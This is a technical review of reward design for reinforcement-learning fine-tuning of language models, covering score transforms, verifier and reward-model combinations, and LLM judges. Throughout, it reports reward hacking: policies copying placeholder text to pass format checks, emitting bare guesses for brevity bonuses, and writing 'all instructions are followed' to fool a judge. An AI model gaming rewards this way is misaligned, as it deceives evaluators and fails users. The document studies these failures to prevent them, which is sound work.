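For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set each prompt's reference score at a value that about 85% of the starting model's answers would fall below, estimated from 64 answers. If the reference is too low, nearly every answer gets close to the maximum and learning stalls. If it is too high, the curve is almost a straight line and the transform adds almost nothing to the raw score. Using a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than no transform, which is the most direct evidence here against a global threshold. With suitable references, the policy improved more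 at every level of KL divergence they compared. It also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

Fu and colleagues compared these transforms in a single setting, training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. They measured how often a judge preferred each final policy to the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, so a policy that had not improved would score 50%. Training on the raw score gave 0.1%, the log-sigmoid gave 47.6%, rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, and PAR gave 70.8%.

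They also tested a sigmoid close to a hard threshold, $\sigma(3(S-S_{\text{ref}}-3))$, which stays near zero until an answer scores about 3 points above the reference. At the reference score, its slope is almost 700 times smaller than PAR's. The policy learned slowly at first, because few of its answers differed in reward, and training later led to reward hacking. This sigmoid is both steep and centered 3 points above the reference, so the result may be due more to the threshold's position than to its sharpness.

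Their data give a rough idea of where the curve should flatten. The reward model's estimated chance that an answer would beat the reference matched the judge's verdicts until it rose above about 80%, which corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference.

None of these experiments included a verifier. PAR's benefit was smaller with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues think that PAR helps mainly by stabilising the second network that PPO trains, which GRPO lacks. Under GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, but only to about 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B's win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

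GRPO's normalisation also removes part of the case for smoothing. A designer could replace the step in the rule of Pyatkin and colleagues with

$$F=V-0.5+1.5\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{S-\alpha}{T}\right)\quad\text{for } V>0,$$

where a smaller $T$ makes the curve steeper. At $T=1$, scores of 6.99 and 7.01 then differ by less than 0.01 in reward. If the group also contains invalid answers, both valid answers get nearly the same advantage, as they should. But if all four answers are valid and score 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1, dividing by the standard deviation turns the tiny difference into a full-sized update, whereas the hard threshold would have left the policy unchanged. Smoothing is therefore safer when the designer omits that division, or rounds the transformed score so that negligible differences disappear.

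## Combining continuous reward-model scores with a verifier

A threshold records only whether a reward-model score is high enough. To use the rest of the score, a designer can add it to the verifier reward. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, used the sum

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\,S(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x,y),$$

where $S$ is the reward-model score and each $a_i$ is the result of a separate check. They set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1. To check constraints, a language model reads the prompt and writes a Python verifier for each constraint it finds, and $a_i$ is the share that the answer satisfies. They tested the sum on pairs of answers in which only one met every constraint. When the other answer broke just one constraint, the reward model alone picked the valid answer 59.5% of the time, and the sum picked it 78.0% of the time.

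Peng and colleagues used the sum to choose the best of 32 answers and to build preference pairs for DPO. Both uses depend only on which answer scores higher. GRPO also depends on how far apart the rewards are, and this makes a plain sum riskier. Suppose a reward model gives the four answers to the sky prompt these scores:

| Rollout | Verifier | Reward-model score | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
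| The 32-word explanation | 1 | 8 | 9 | +0.96 |
| "Scattering." | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.35 |
| An accurate explanation in 55 words | 0 | 9 | 9 | +0.96 |
| A rambling answer in 70 words | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.58 |

GRPO now discourages "Scattering.", but it reinforces the explanation that broke the word limit just as strongly as the one that kept to it.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. When half the answers pass, the verifier reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the reward-model scores have a standard deviation of 2, the advantage has a correlation of 0.97 with the scores and 0.24 with the verifier reward.

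With the reward $v+\lambda S$, an invalid answer beats a valid one whenever its score is more than $1/\lambda$ higher, so lowering $\lambda$ helps only while scores stay in the expected range. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a mathematics reward model alone, using problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, then to almost zero. When the problems had easily checked answers, training with the same reward model was stable and accuracy was about 80%.

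### HERO: separate ranges for valid and invalid answers

Tao and colleagues' remedy, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), lets the verifier set the range of the reward and the reward model set the position within it. For each prompt, HERO splits the rollouts into valid and invalid ones. Within each set, it rescales the scores to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest:

$$u=\frac{S-\min S}{\max S-\min S+\epsilon},$$

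where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reward is then

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1-\beta+2\beta u, & v=1,\\ -\alpha+2\alpha u, & v=0.\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the widths of the two ranges, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. With both at 0.05, valid answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and invalid ones between −0.05 and 0.05. As long as $\alpha+\beta<1$, every valid answer outranks every invalid one, regardless of their raw scores.

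In the sky example, the full explanation earns 1.05 and "Scattering." earns 0.95, while the two invalid answers earn 0.05 and −0.05. Their advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. The word limit again affects the advantages, but GRPO reinforces "Scattering." almost as strongly as the full explanation.

HERO assumes a verifier that returns 0 or 1. To give partial credit on a prompt with five constraints, a designer would need a separate reward range for each possible number of satisfied constraints. If each range were centered on the fraction satisfied, the centers would be only 0.2 apart, so the half-width of each range would have to stay below 0.1 to prevent overlap.

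HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the answers' reward-model scores. This is meant to help the model learn more from prompts whose answers differ most.

### HERO's results on mathematics

Tao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They tested it on four easy-to-verify sets, whose answers a program can check, and two hard-to-verify sets, for which GPT-4o compared the model's answer with a reference. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2 on the easy-to-verify sets and 47.1 on the hard-to-verify ones.

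| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

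HERO scored highest in every row. The reward model's figures for hard-to-verify training must predate the collapse, because they include 79.6% on MATH-500.

Weighted sums did little or no better than the verifier alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, they scored 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the easy-to-verify tests. On HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-verify sets, they scored between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the verifier alone and 73.2 for HERO. HERO's lead over the best sum is about 30 of the set's 250 problems. HERO's advantage was less consistent with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. HERO again had the highest averages, but after training on easy-to-verify problems it scored 28.4 on HardVerify-Math, compared with 31.6 for the verifier alone.

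Tao and colleagues don't report whether they rescaled the scores before adding them. If they used raw scores, an invalid answer could still get a higher total than a valid one at a verifier weight of 0.9, but only if its reward-model score were more than 9 points higher.

They also tested whether the reward model could replace the verifier. They collected 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math problems and counted an answer as accepted if its reward-model score reached a threshold. Recall is the share of correct answers that a check accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

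| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% |
| Rule-based verifier | 68.4% | 100.0% |

Even at a threshold of 7, more than a fifth of the answers the reward model accepted were wrong. The verifier accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected nearly a third of the correct ones, often because of their format.

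Those rejections may explain why graded scores helped more among invalid answers than among valid ones. When Tao and colleagues graded only the invalid answers, the model scored 61.4 on easy-to-verify tests and 68.4 on hard-to-verify ones. It scored 59.4 and 62.2 in the comparison run, which apparently graded only the valid answers. They suggest that grades on invalid answers penalise many kinds of reasoning error. Some of the "invalid" answers were probably also correct, and a graded score restores part of the credit the verifier withheld.

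Neither benefit carries over well to constraint following. A word counter rarely rejects a valid answer, so there is little lost credit to restore. A better mathematical argument is often closer to a correct result, but a more helpful answer isn't necessarily closer to the word limit. In IF-RLVR, the important differences are among the valid answers. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem are usually about equally useful to the user, but a full explanation is far more useful than the one-word answer "Scattering." HERO's experiments measured correctness, so they don't show how well HERO would separate answers like these.

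### How normalisation changes HERO

HERO's narrow ranges should keep the reward model's influence small, but dividing by the standard deviation can undo this, for example when all four rollouts in a group are valid and their scores are evenly spaced.

| HERO reward | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | −1.34 | −0.050 |
| 0.983 | −0.45 | −0.017 |
| 1.017 | +0.45 | +0.017 |
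| 1.050 | +1.34 | +0.050 |

HERO's rescaling adds to the problem by stretching small differences in raw score. The best and worst valid answers receive 1.05 and 0.95 even if their raw scores were 7.03 and 7.00, unless $\epsilon$ is large enough to matter. The same stretching occurs when every rollout is invalid. In constraint following, the reward model alone would therefore determine the differences in reward on the easiest prompts, where every answer passes, and on the hardest, where none does.

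In mixed groups the reward model has the opposite problem. With eight rollouts and ranges of ±0.05, the mean reward stays below 0.95 if at least one answer is invalid. Every valid answer earns at least 0.95, so its advantage is always positive. "Scattering." would lose probability only in groups where all eight answers pass.

A wider range for valid answers would change this. In the sky group, setting $\beta$ to 0.6 and leaving $\alpha$ at 0.05 gives "Scattering." a reward of 0.4 and an advantage of −0.15, similar to the result under the two-level threshold rule, and still ranks it above both invalid answers. Tao and colleagues found that a setting of 0.05 worked best on easily checked problems and that 0.1 or 0.2 helped on mixed ones. Those settings suit mathematics, where valid answers differ little in value, but are probably too narrow for response quality.

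Dividing by the group's standard deviation also cancels the weight that HERO gives each prompt, because it removes any factor shared by all the rewards in a group. Tao and colleagues cite the original GRPO, which includes this division, and never mention removing it. Yet they report that the weight raised scores from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easy-to-verify tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on HardVerify-Math.

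They may have dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation without reporting it. They may also have applied the weight after normalisation, since they call it "advantage reweighting" even though their formula multiplies the reward. Or the gain may be ordinary variation between runs, because 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math is only about ten problems. Their description doesn't show which explanation is right. Anyone copying the method needs to know whether to keep the division, because the narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence in uniform groups only without it.

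### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying the rewards can penalise empty answers more strongly than adding them does. *CTRL-RAG* (2026), which trains models to answer from retrieved documents, combines a 0-or-1 accuracy reward with an unbounded score for how well the documents support the answer. It rescales the score to 0–1 across the group, then multiplies it by the accuracy reward. An answer that faithfully repeats an error in a document therefore earns nothing, whereas a weighted sum would give it partial credit.

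This rule gives the full explanation in the sky example 0.86 and every other answer 0, so GRPO treats "Scattering." the same as an answer that broke the limit. But the lowest-scoring answer in a group always gets zero, even if all the answers are valid and good. If the only valid answer also has the lowest score, every reward is zero and the group gives no training signal.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a verifier with a discriminator, a network that scores how closely a solution resembles human work, and compared adding the two scores with multiplying them. The choice made little difference for bug fixing. On another coding task, the policy easily found ways to cheat the verifier. Adding the scores still gave a cheating solution the verifier's share of the reward, whereas multiplying them reduced its reward to zero once the discriminator detected the cheating. An answer like "Scattering."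 presents the same problem, because it earns full marks from the verifier and a reward model can easily identify it as poor.

### Normalising each reward separately

Another approach is to put the rewards on the same scale before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give each reward its own advantage:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the rollouts for one prompt. A final step standardises $A_i$ over the whole training batch, so that the updates don't grow as the designer adds rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each reward separately in this way, but without weights or the batch step.

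Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. When one rollout earns neither reward, GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether the other earns one reward or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±1 if the other rollout earns one reward and ±2 if it earns both.

The sky scores come out like this:

| Rollout | From the verifier | From the score | Total before the batch step |
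|---|---|---|---|
| The 32-word explanation | +1 | +0.73 | +1.73 |
| "Scattering." | +1 | −1.46 | −0.46 |
| An accurate explanation in 55 words | −1 | +1.10 | +0.10 |
| A rambling answer in 70 words | −1 | −0.37 | −1.37 |

This is better than the plain sum because the valid explanation clearly scores highest. But GDPO doesn't guarantee that valid answers rank above invalid ones, and here the 55-word explanation scores higher than "Scattering." Many users would agree with that order, though a user who needs text to fit a fixed space would not.

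Separate normalisation can also rank an invalid answer above a valid one because of a small difference in reward-model scores. Suppose the verifier gives valid answers 1 and invalid answers 0, and the reward model scores two valid answers 7.0 and 7.1 and two invalid ones 7.2 and 7.3. GDPO normalises the verifier rewards to +1 and −1, and the reward-model scores to a range of −1.34 to +1.34. The invalid answer with 7.3 then totals +0.34 and the valid one with 7.0 totals −0.34, whereas a plain sum would have put the valid answer ahead by 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.3 gap between their reward-model scores means a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 57% of the time.

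Ichihara and colleagues tested a version that avoids this stretching. It normalises each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured once on a separate dataset before training. This version prevented reward hacking almost as well as normalising within each group, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than the group statistics. However, the right values differ between datasets and may change as the policy improves.

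### Evidence for separate normalisation

The clearest results for normalising each reward separately come from tasks where one reward would otherwise dominate. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, partly by writing in English, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With separate normalisation, the figure was 68.8%.

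Ichihara and colleagues' test on ordinary instructions is more relevant to response quality, but its results are less encouraging. It combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. For Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO raised the reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81, while the length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising the rewards separately left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict, but it also means that the policy learned very little.

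*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applied GDPO to text-to-image generation, using a Bradley–Terry preference score and a checklist scored 0 or 1. These are the same types of reward as when IF-RLVR is combined with a reward model. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO improved both. GDPO also raised the checklist score more than training on the checklist alone did.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, trained a model to suggest image edits in Alibaba's Qwen App. They found that a reward model trained on users' clicks was easy to exploit with malformed, long or repetitive text, so they added rewards for format, length and variety, and normalised each one separately. The share of suggestions that didn't fit the image still rose from 3.0% to 3.7%, because no reward checked for this fault. Adding a verifier for it reduced the share to 0.9%, and experts rated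 the suggestions as highly as before.

Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, on a task where models had to call software tools correctly and in a set format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-1.5B | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
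| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without division, the format reward was probably too small relative to the correctness reward for the policy to learn from it. With division, a difference in format could produce a full-sized update in groups that tied on correctness. Dropping the division keeps the effect of a minor reward small, which helps when that reward is unreliable but hurts when the policy needs to learn from it.

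### When one reward is easier to earn

Two rewards on the same scale can still differ in how hard they are to earn. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models learned to meet the length limit within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped while they did. Correctness recovered better under GDPO. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, accuracy on the AIME competition was 29.4% under GDPO and 23.1% under GRPO, compared with 29.8% before training. GDPO also left fewer answers over the limit (6.5% compared with 10.8%).

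Changing the weights had little effect. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only at 0.25 did the share clearly rise. Liu and colleagues then gave the length point only to correct answers:

| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
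| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this condition, GDPO improved on the original model's accuracy while still shortening most of its long answers. Changing the weights now also had a steady effect.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which answers under 200 tokens earn a bonus. It proves that in a simplified model of GRPO with two equally weighted rewards, the policy ends up pursuing the one it can earn more reliably, whatever it preferred at the start. To avoid this, the paper proposes scoring a wrong answer 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1.

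| Reward, with Qwen3-4B | Problems solved within four attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Equal sum, without division | 21.2% | 9 |
| Separate normalisation | 21.7% | 9 |
| Reward only if both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity bonus only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

The nine-token answers were bare guesses. Separate normalisation didn't prevent them because it adjusts the scale of the rewards, and the problem was how hard they were to obtain. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short also failed, because a guess is always short and sometimes right, while a sound 300-token solution received no reward. Multiplying a verifier's score by a quality score carries a similar risk if sound but imperfect answers get almost no credit.

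In both sets of experiments, the successful rule made the easy reward depend on the hard one. Constraint following often reverses the roles. A one-word answer always meets the 40-word limit, so the verifier's reward is the easy one and quality is the hard one. A rule that counts quality only for valid answers puts the easy reward first. Following the logic of these experiments, the designer would instead give credit for the constraint only when quality is high enough:

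$$r=q+v\cdot\mathbf 1[q\ge t].$$

If the four sky answers have quality scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold $t$ is 0.5, their rewards are 1.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The valid explanation gets an advantage of +1.58, the accurate 55-word answer gets +0.08, and "Scattering." gets −1.08, the lowest of the four.

This ordering would be wrong for machine-readable output, where an invalid answer is useless. It also fits some constraints badly. For example, a rule against repeating any word may be harder to satisfy than the request itself. The ordering also relies heavily on the reward model, which the policy can learn to exploit during training.

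Li, Woo and colleagues propose a way to choose which reward should come first. They train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. A large shift suggests that the policy has found a shortcut that the original model almost never used. In their experiments, this method always selected correctness. But it assumes that at least one reward has no such shortcut, and a designer who combines a constraint verifier with a preference model may not have such a reward. A constraint verifier accepts "config" as an explanation of a function, and Zhang and colleagues' click model gave high scores to malformed text.

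## LLM judges as gates and penalties

A reward model returns a number that the designer must interpret, whereas an LLM judge can answer a specific question, such as whether a text explains why the sky is blue. Designers build the judge's verdict into the reward in three main ways. A veto grants the verifier's reward only if the judge also accepts the response. A checklist combines the judge's criteria with the verifiable constraints, and the reward is the share that the response meets. A deduction subtracts points from the verifier's reward if the judge finds a specified fault.

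The table shows the advantages that each design gives the four sky answers. The checklist requires an answer to have at most 40 words, name the cause, and explain how that cause makes the sky blue. The rambling answer meets only the second requirement, naming the cause. The deduction is half a point for any answer that explains nothing, which here is only "Scattering."

| Rollout | Veto | Checklist | Deduction |
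|---|---|---|---|
| The 32-word explanation | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.51 |
| "Scattering." | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| An accurate explanation in 55 words | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| A rambling answer in 70 words | −0.58 | −1.41 | −0.90 |

Only the veto puts the reward for "Scattering." below the group's mean. Its checklist score of two out of three equals the mean, and the half-point deduction is too small to lower it enough, as a length penalty of that size would be. But the veto also gives the accurate 55-word explanation the same reward as the ramble.

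### IFDecorator's intent check

Guo and colleagues use a veto in IFDecorator. Scripts test length, format and keywords, and an LLM judge grades softer constraints, such as style, with a list of yes/no questions. The veto, called IntentCheck, asks whether the answer fulfils what the user wanted. The reward is

$$R(y)=\text{IntentCheck}(y)\;\wedge\;\text{Scripts}(y)\;\wedge\;\text{Criteria}(y),$$

where $\wedge$ is logical AND. A single failure reduces the reward to 0.

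The IntentCheck prompt has a slot for the instruction without its strict constraints, much as Pyatkin and colleagues' test of response quality does. The judge checks in order whether the answer addresses the instruction, is logically coherent, suits the type of task and is safe, then answers YES or NO, with no partial credit allowed.

A run without IntentCheck produced the kind of answer that IntentCheck should reject. One prompt asked the policy to say whether a restaurant review was positive or negative and to explain briefly. The answer had to be in all capitals, with at least two passages in italics. The policy wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". It had copied the words that the prompt used to illustrate italics.

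Guo and colleagues measure such behaviour with trap prompts called trip wires, each of which has a list of known shortcuts. The shortcuts are of four kinds: copied placeholders such as "[name]", lists of dummy entries, repetition that fills a word or character quota, and section markers copied without content. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the answer matches at least one listed shortcut.

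The trip wires are never part of the reward. If they were, the policy could learn to avoid the listed patterns without becoming more helpful. The trip wires detect only the patterns on the list, so the response "Scattering." would count as clean because it contains no placeholder or repetition.

### Which runs the figures compare

The headline figures come from several different runs.

| Result | Run |
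|---|---|
| Hack rate of 7.60% | With IntentCheck |
| Hack rate of 14.53% | The comparison for 7.60%, with no run or training step named |
| Hack rate of 65.74% | The peak of a run with scripts alone |
| IFEval accuracy of 90.0% | Without IntentCheck |
| IFEval accuracy of 83.73% | Complete method, 32-billion-parameter judge |
| IFEval accuracy of 81.89% | Complete method, 7-billion-parameter judge |

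Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Their text doesn't specify whether 14.53% is the rate for a model trained without the check or for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose rate they also plotted. If it is the rate for a model trained without the check, then adding the check nearly halved the hack rate after training. If it is the original model's rate, then training with the check made the model hack less often than it did before training.

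IntentCheck probably accounts for most of the gap between script-only training and the complete method, because removing the judged criteria raised the hack rate only slightly. Comparing 65.74% with 7.60% would still exaggerate its effect, since 65.74% is a peak and the script-only run also lacked those criteria.

The veto lowers the IFEval score. If the 90.0% run also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 72.64%, adding IntentCheck removed about 6 of the 17 points gained from training. Not all of that loss matters to users, since some of the lost points presumably came from answers that passed by copying placeholders.

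The hack rate still fell substantially with a 7B judge, and the 32B judge was only marginally better. But the average over 12 tests of general ability rose from 66.95 before training to 67.18 with the 32B judge, while it fell to 64.70 with the 7B judge. Because the same model also graded the softer constraints, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of IntentCheck.

Guo and colleagues also report that the 7B policy's score on WildBench, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 18.32 to 30.72. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both supervised the training and judged this test, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. On FollowBench, where GPT-4o judged answers to open-ended questions, the average rose from 52.01% to 56.08%, but the score on content constraints fell from 57.60% to 48.80%.

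### What a veto costs

A veto makes positive rewards rarer. Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers meet a constraint and a quarter of those are good. With five rollouts per prompt, as in IFDecorator, 33% of groups have no passing answer when a verifier is used alone. Adding an accurate veto raises that share to 77%, and the policy learns nothing from groups with no passing answer.

Some of that lost signal was harmful. If the only valid answer in a group is "Scattering.", training with the verifier alone would strongly reinforce it, whereas the veto leaves the policy unchanged. But the veto also gives the policy few chances to learn to write a full answer under a hard constraint.

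Guo and colleagues deal with this by filtering prompts for difficulty. They had a 32B model answer each candidate prompt eight times and kept the prompts it passed at least once but no more than half the time. This left 7,324 prompts and removed 10,772 that the model never passed. Further filtering, mainly to remove mathematics, code and reasoning, reduced the training set to 3,625. Without the difficulty filter, IFEval accuracy was 4.62 points lower. Some of the discarded prompts are contradictory, so no method could use them, but others have hard constraints that a better policy might learn to satisfy.

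The veto also turns the judge's errors into training errors. Let full answers meet the constraint with probability $p_f$ and empty ones with probability $p_e$, and let the judge accept them at rates $t$ and $a$. The full answers earn more on average only if

$$p_f\,t>p_e\,a.$$

In the earlier example of the 40-word limit, $p_f=0.6$ and $p_e=1$. If the judge accepts 90% of full answers, the veto works as long as the judge accepts fewer than 54% of empty ones. If the rule instead forbids repeating any word, and only 5% of full answers obey it, the same judge must accept fewer than 4.5% of empty answers. If it accepted 5% of them, the policy would earn more reward on average by writing empty answers.

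A single mistake can also have a large effect. If the judge wrongly accepts one answer in a group of five and the rest fail, that answer gets an advantage of +2.

### Code for counting, a judge for the rest

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) tested how to divide the checks between programs and an LLM judge, first using pairs of answers in which one followed the instruction better. When the worse answer broke only rules about length, format or keywords, generated code picked the better answer 60.6% of the time, and the judge, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B, picked it 31.5% of the time. When the worse answer broke only rules about style or content, the code picked the better answer 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%.

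Their training reward checks the first group of constraints with code and the second with QwQ-32B. Each check returns 1 only if the answer meets every constraint in its group, and the reward is the average of the two. They trained Tülu 3 SFT, the Tülu model before preference training, on about 22,000 prompts and then removed parts of the reward. The CFBench benchmark covers a wide range of constraint types.

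| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 32.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 42.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 41.0 |
| Judge for style and content only | 76.2 | 39.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 32.0 |
| Code and a judge without long reasoning | 76.9 | 38.0 |

The first two rewards are the most useful to compare because both cover every constraint. Replacing code with a judge lowered the IFEval score by 2.8 points. The code-only run did worst, but the code didn't check about 78% of the training constraints, which concerned style, content or other matters, so this run had far less to learn from. During training, rewards rose further with the judge alone than with code alone. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge may be easier to fit or hack.

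Their judge grades whether an answer meets the constraints, but not whether it serves the request. An answer about solar panels could be friendly in tone and 160 words long without explaining how the panels work. Even so, the AlpacaEval 2 score of Tülu 3 SFT rose from 7.9 to 22.0, though that of a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The ablation covers only constraint benchmarks, so it can't show whether the judge caused the first model's improvement.

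Reasoning judges are slow. QwQ-32B needed eight GPUs and about 180 seconds to grade a batch of 512 answers, which was roughly 80% of each training step's time. Peng and colleagues trained a 7B judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The smaller judge took 120 seconds on one GPU, but the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the policy trained with QwQ-32B.

### Checklists and the judge's error rate

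In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used a judge for all the grading, although a program could check every constraint in their data. The programs let them measure the judge's mistakes. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each of 56,339 prompts into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes/no questions. A separate model graded every item, and the reward was the share of items it accepted.

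Dash and colleagues illustrate the reward with a prompt that asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with authors and reasons, and "Happy reading!" at the end. A complete answer scores 1.0, one that leaves out the authors scores 0.8, and a reply that the writer prefers science fiction scores 0.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, IFEval accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.2%, and with GPT-OSS-120B to 85.0%. Training on the exact programs reached 88.9%. The judges achieved this despite frequent errors on individual answers:

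| Judge and method | Accepts answers or items that pass | Accepts answers or items that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, whole answer | 47.7% | 33.8% |
| 20B, item by item | 87.3% | 28.3% |
| 120B, whole answer | 55.2% | 29.1% |
| 120B, item by item | 86.0% | 28.8% |

Some of the rejections in the whole-answer rows reflect the judge's view of the content rather than mistakes about the constraints. For example, a policy asked for two science fiction books might list *1984* and *Brave New World*, and a judge might reject them as political fiction. The program would accept the answer because it only counts list entries and looks for a closing phrase. If a judge this strict were used as a veto, it would withhold the reward from an answer most users would be happy with.

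The error rates show how blurred the checklist reward becomes. With the 20B judge, an answer that truly meets a share $s$ of the items scores on average

$$0.283+0.590\,s.$$

The complete book list therefore averages 0.87 and the list without authors averages 0.76. If errors on the five items are independent, each score varies by about 0.15 from one grading to the next, so the judge will often score the incomplete list higher. Training can still work because these errors partly cancel over thousands of groups, but errors that always favour the same kind of answer do not.

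Grading item by item with a checklist helped the weaker judge more. With the 20B judge, whole-answer grading reached 80.8% on IFEval, 3.4 points below the checklist. With the 120B judge, whole-answer grading scored slightly higher than the checklist, at 85.6%.

The checklist mattered at least as much as the size of the judge. After 200 steps with the 20B judge, accuracy was 75.1% with checklists written by the starting policy, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true constraints. A checklist can include questions about the request, such as whether each bullet point is about Paris, but IFEval doesn't measure whether those questions made the answers more useful.

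Partial credit does not always work better than an all-or-nothing reward. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick with checklists written by a fine-tuned model. They tested it on human-written prompts and checklists, counting an answer as correct only if it met every criterion. The untrained model averaged 51.4%. Rewarding only answers that met the whole checklist raised this to 58.1%, while rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised it to 53.6%. They also report 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two rewards, although the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%. The all-or-nothing reward has an advantage on this benchmark because it matches the scoring rule. He and colleagues also suggest that the fractional reward lets in more of the judge's errors on single criteria.

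### How policies fool their judges

In early experiments by He and colleagues, the policy learned to write claims such as "all instructions are followed" in its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeservedly high scores. They added two criteria to every checklist, requiring that the answer contain no odd artefacts, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and that its last sentence be complete.

Their evidence that this worked is a qualitative comparison of answers. In one example, a user asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria, the policy followed most of the jokes with a note on the requirements they met, revised one of them, and repeated the set until the text broke off. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped.

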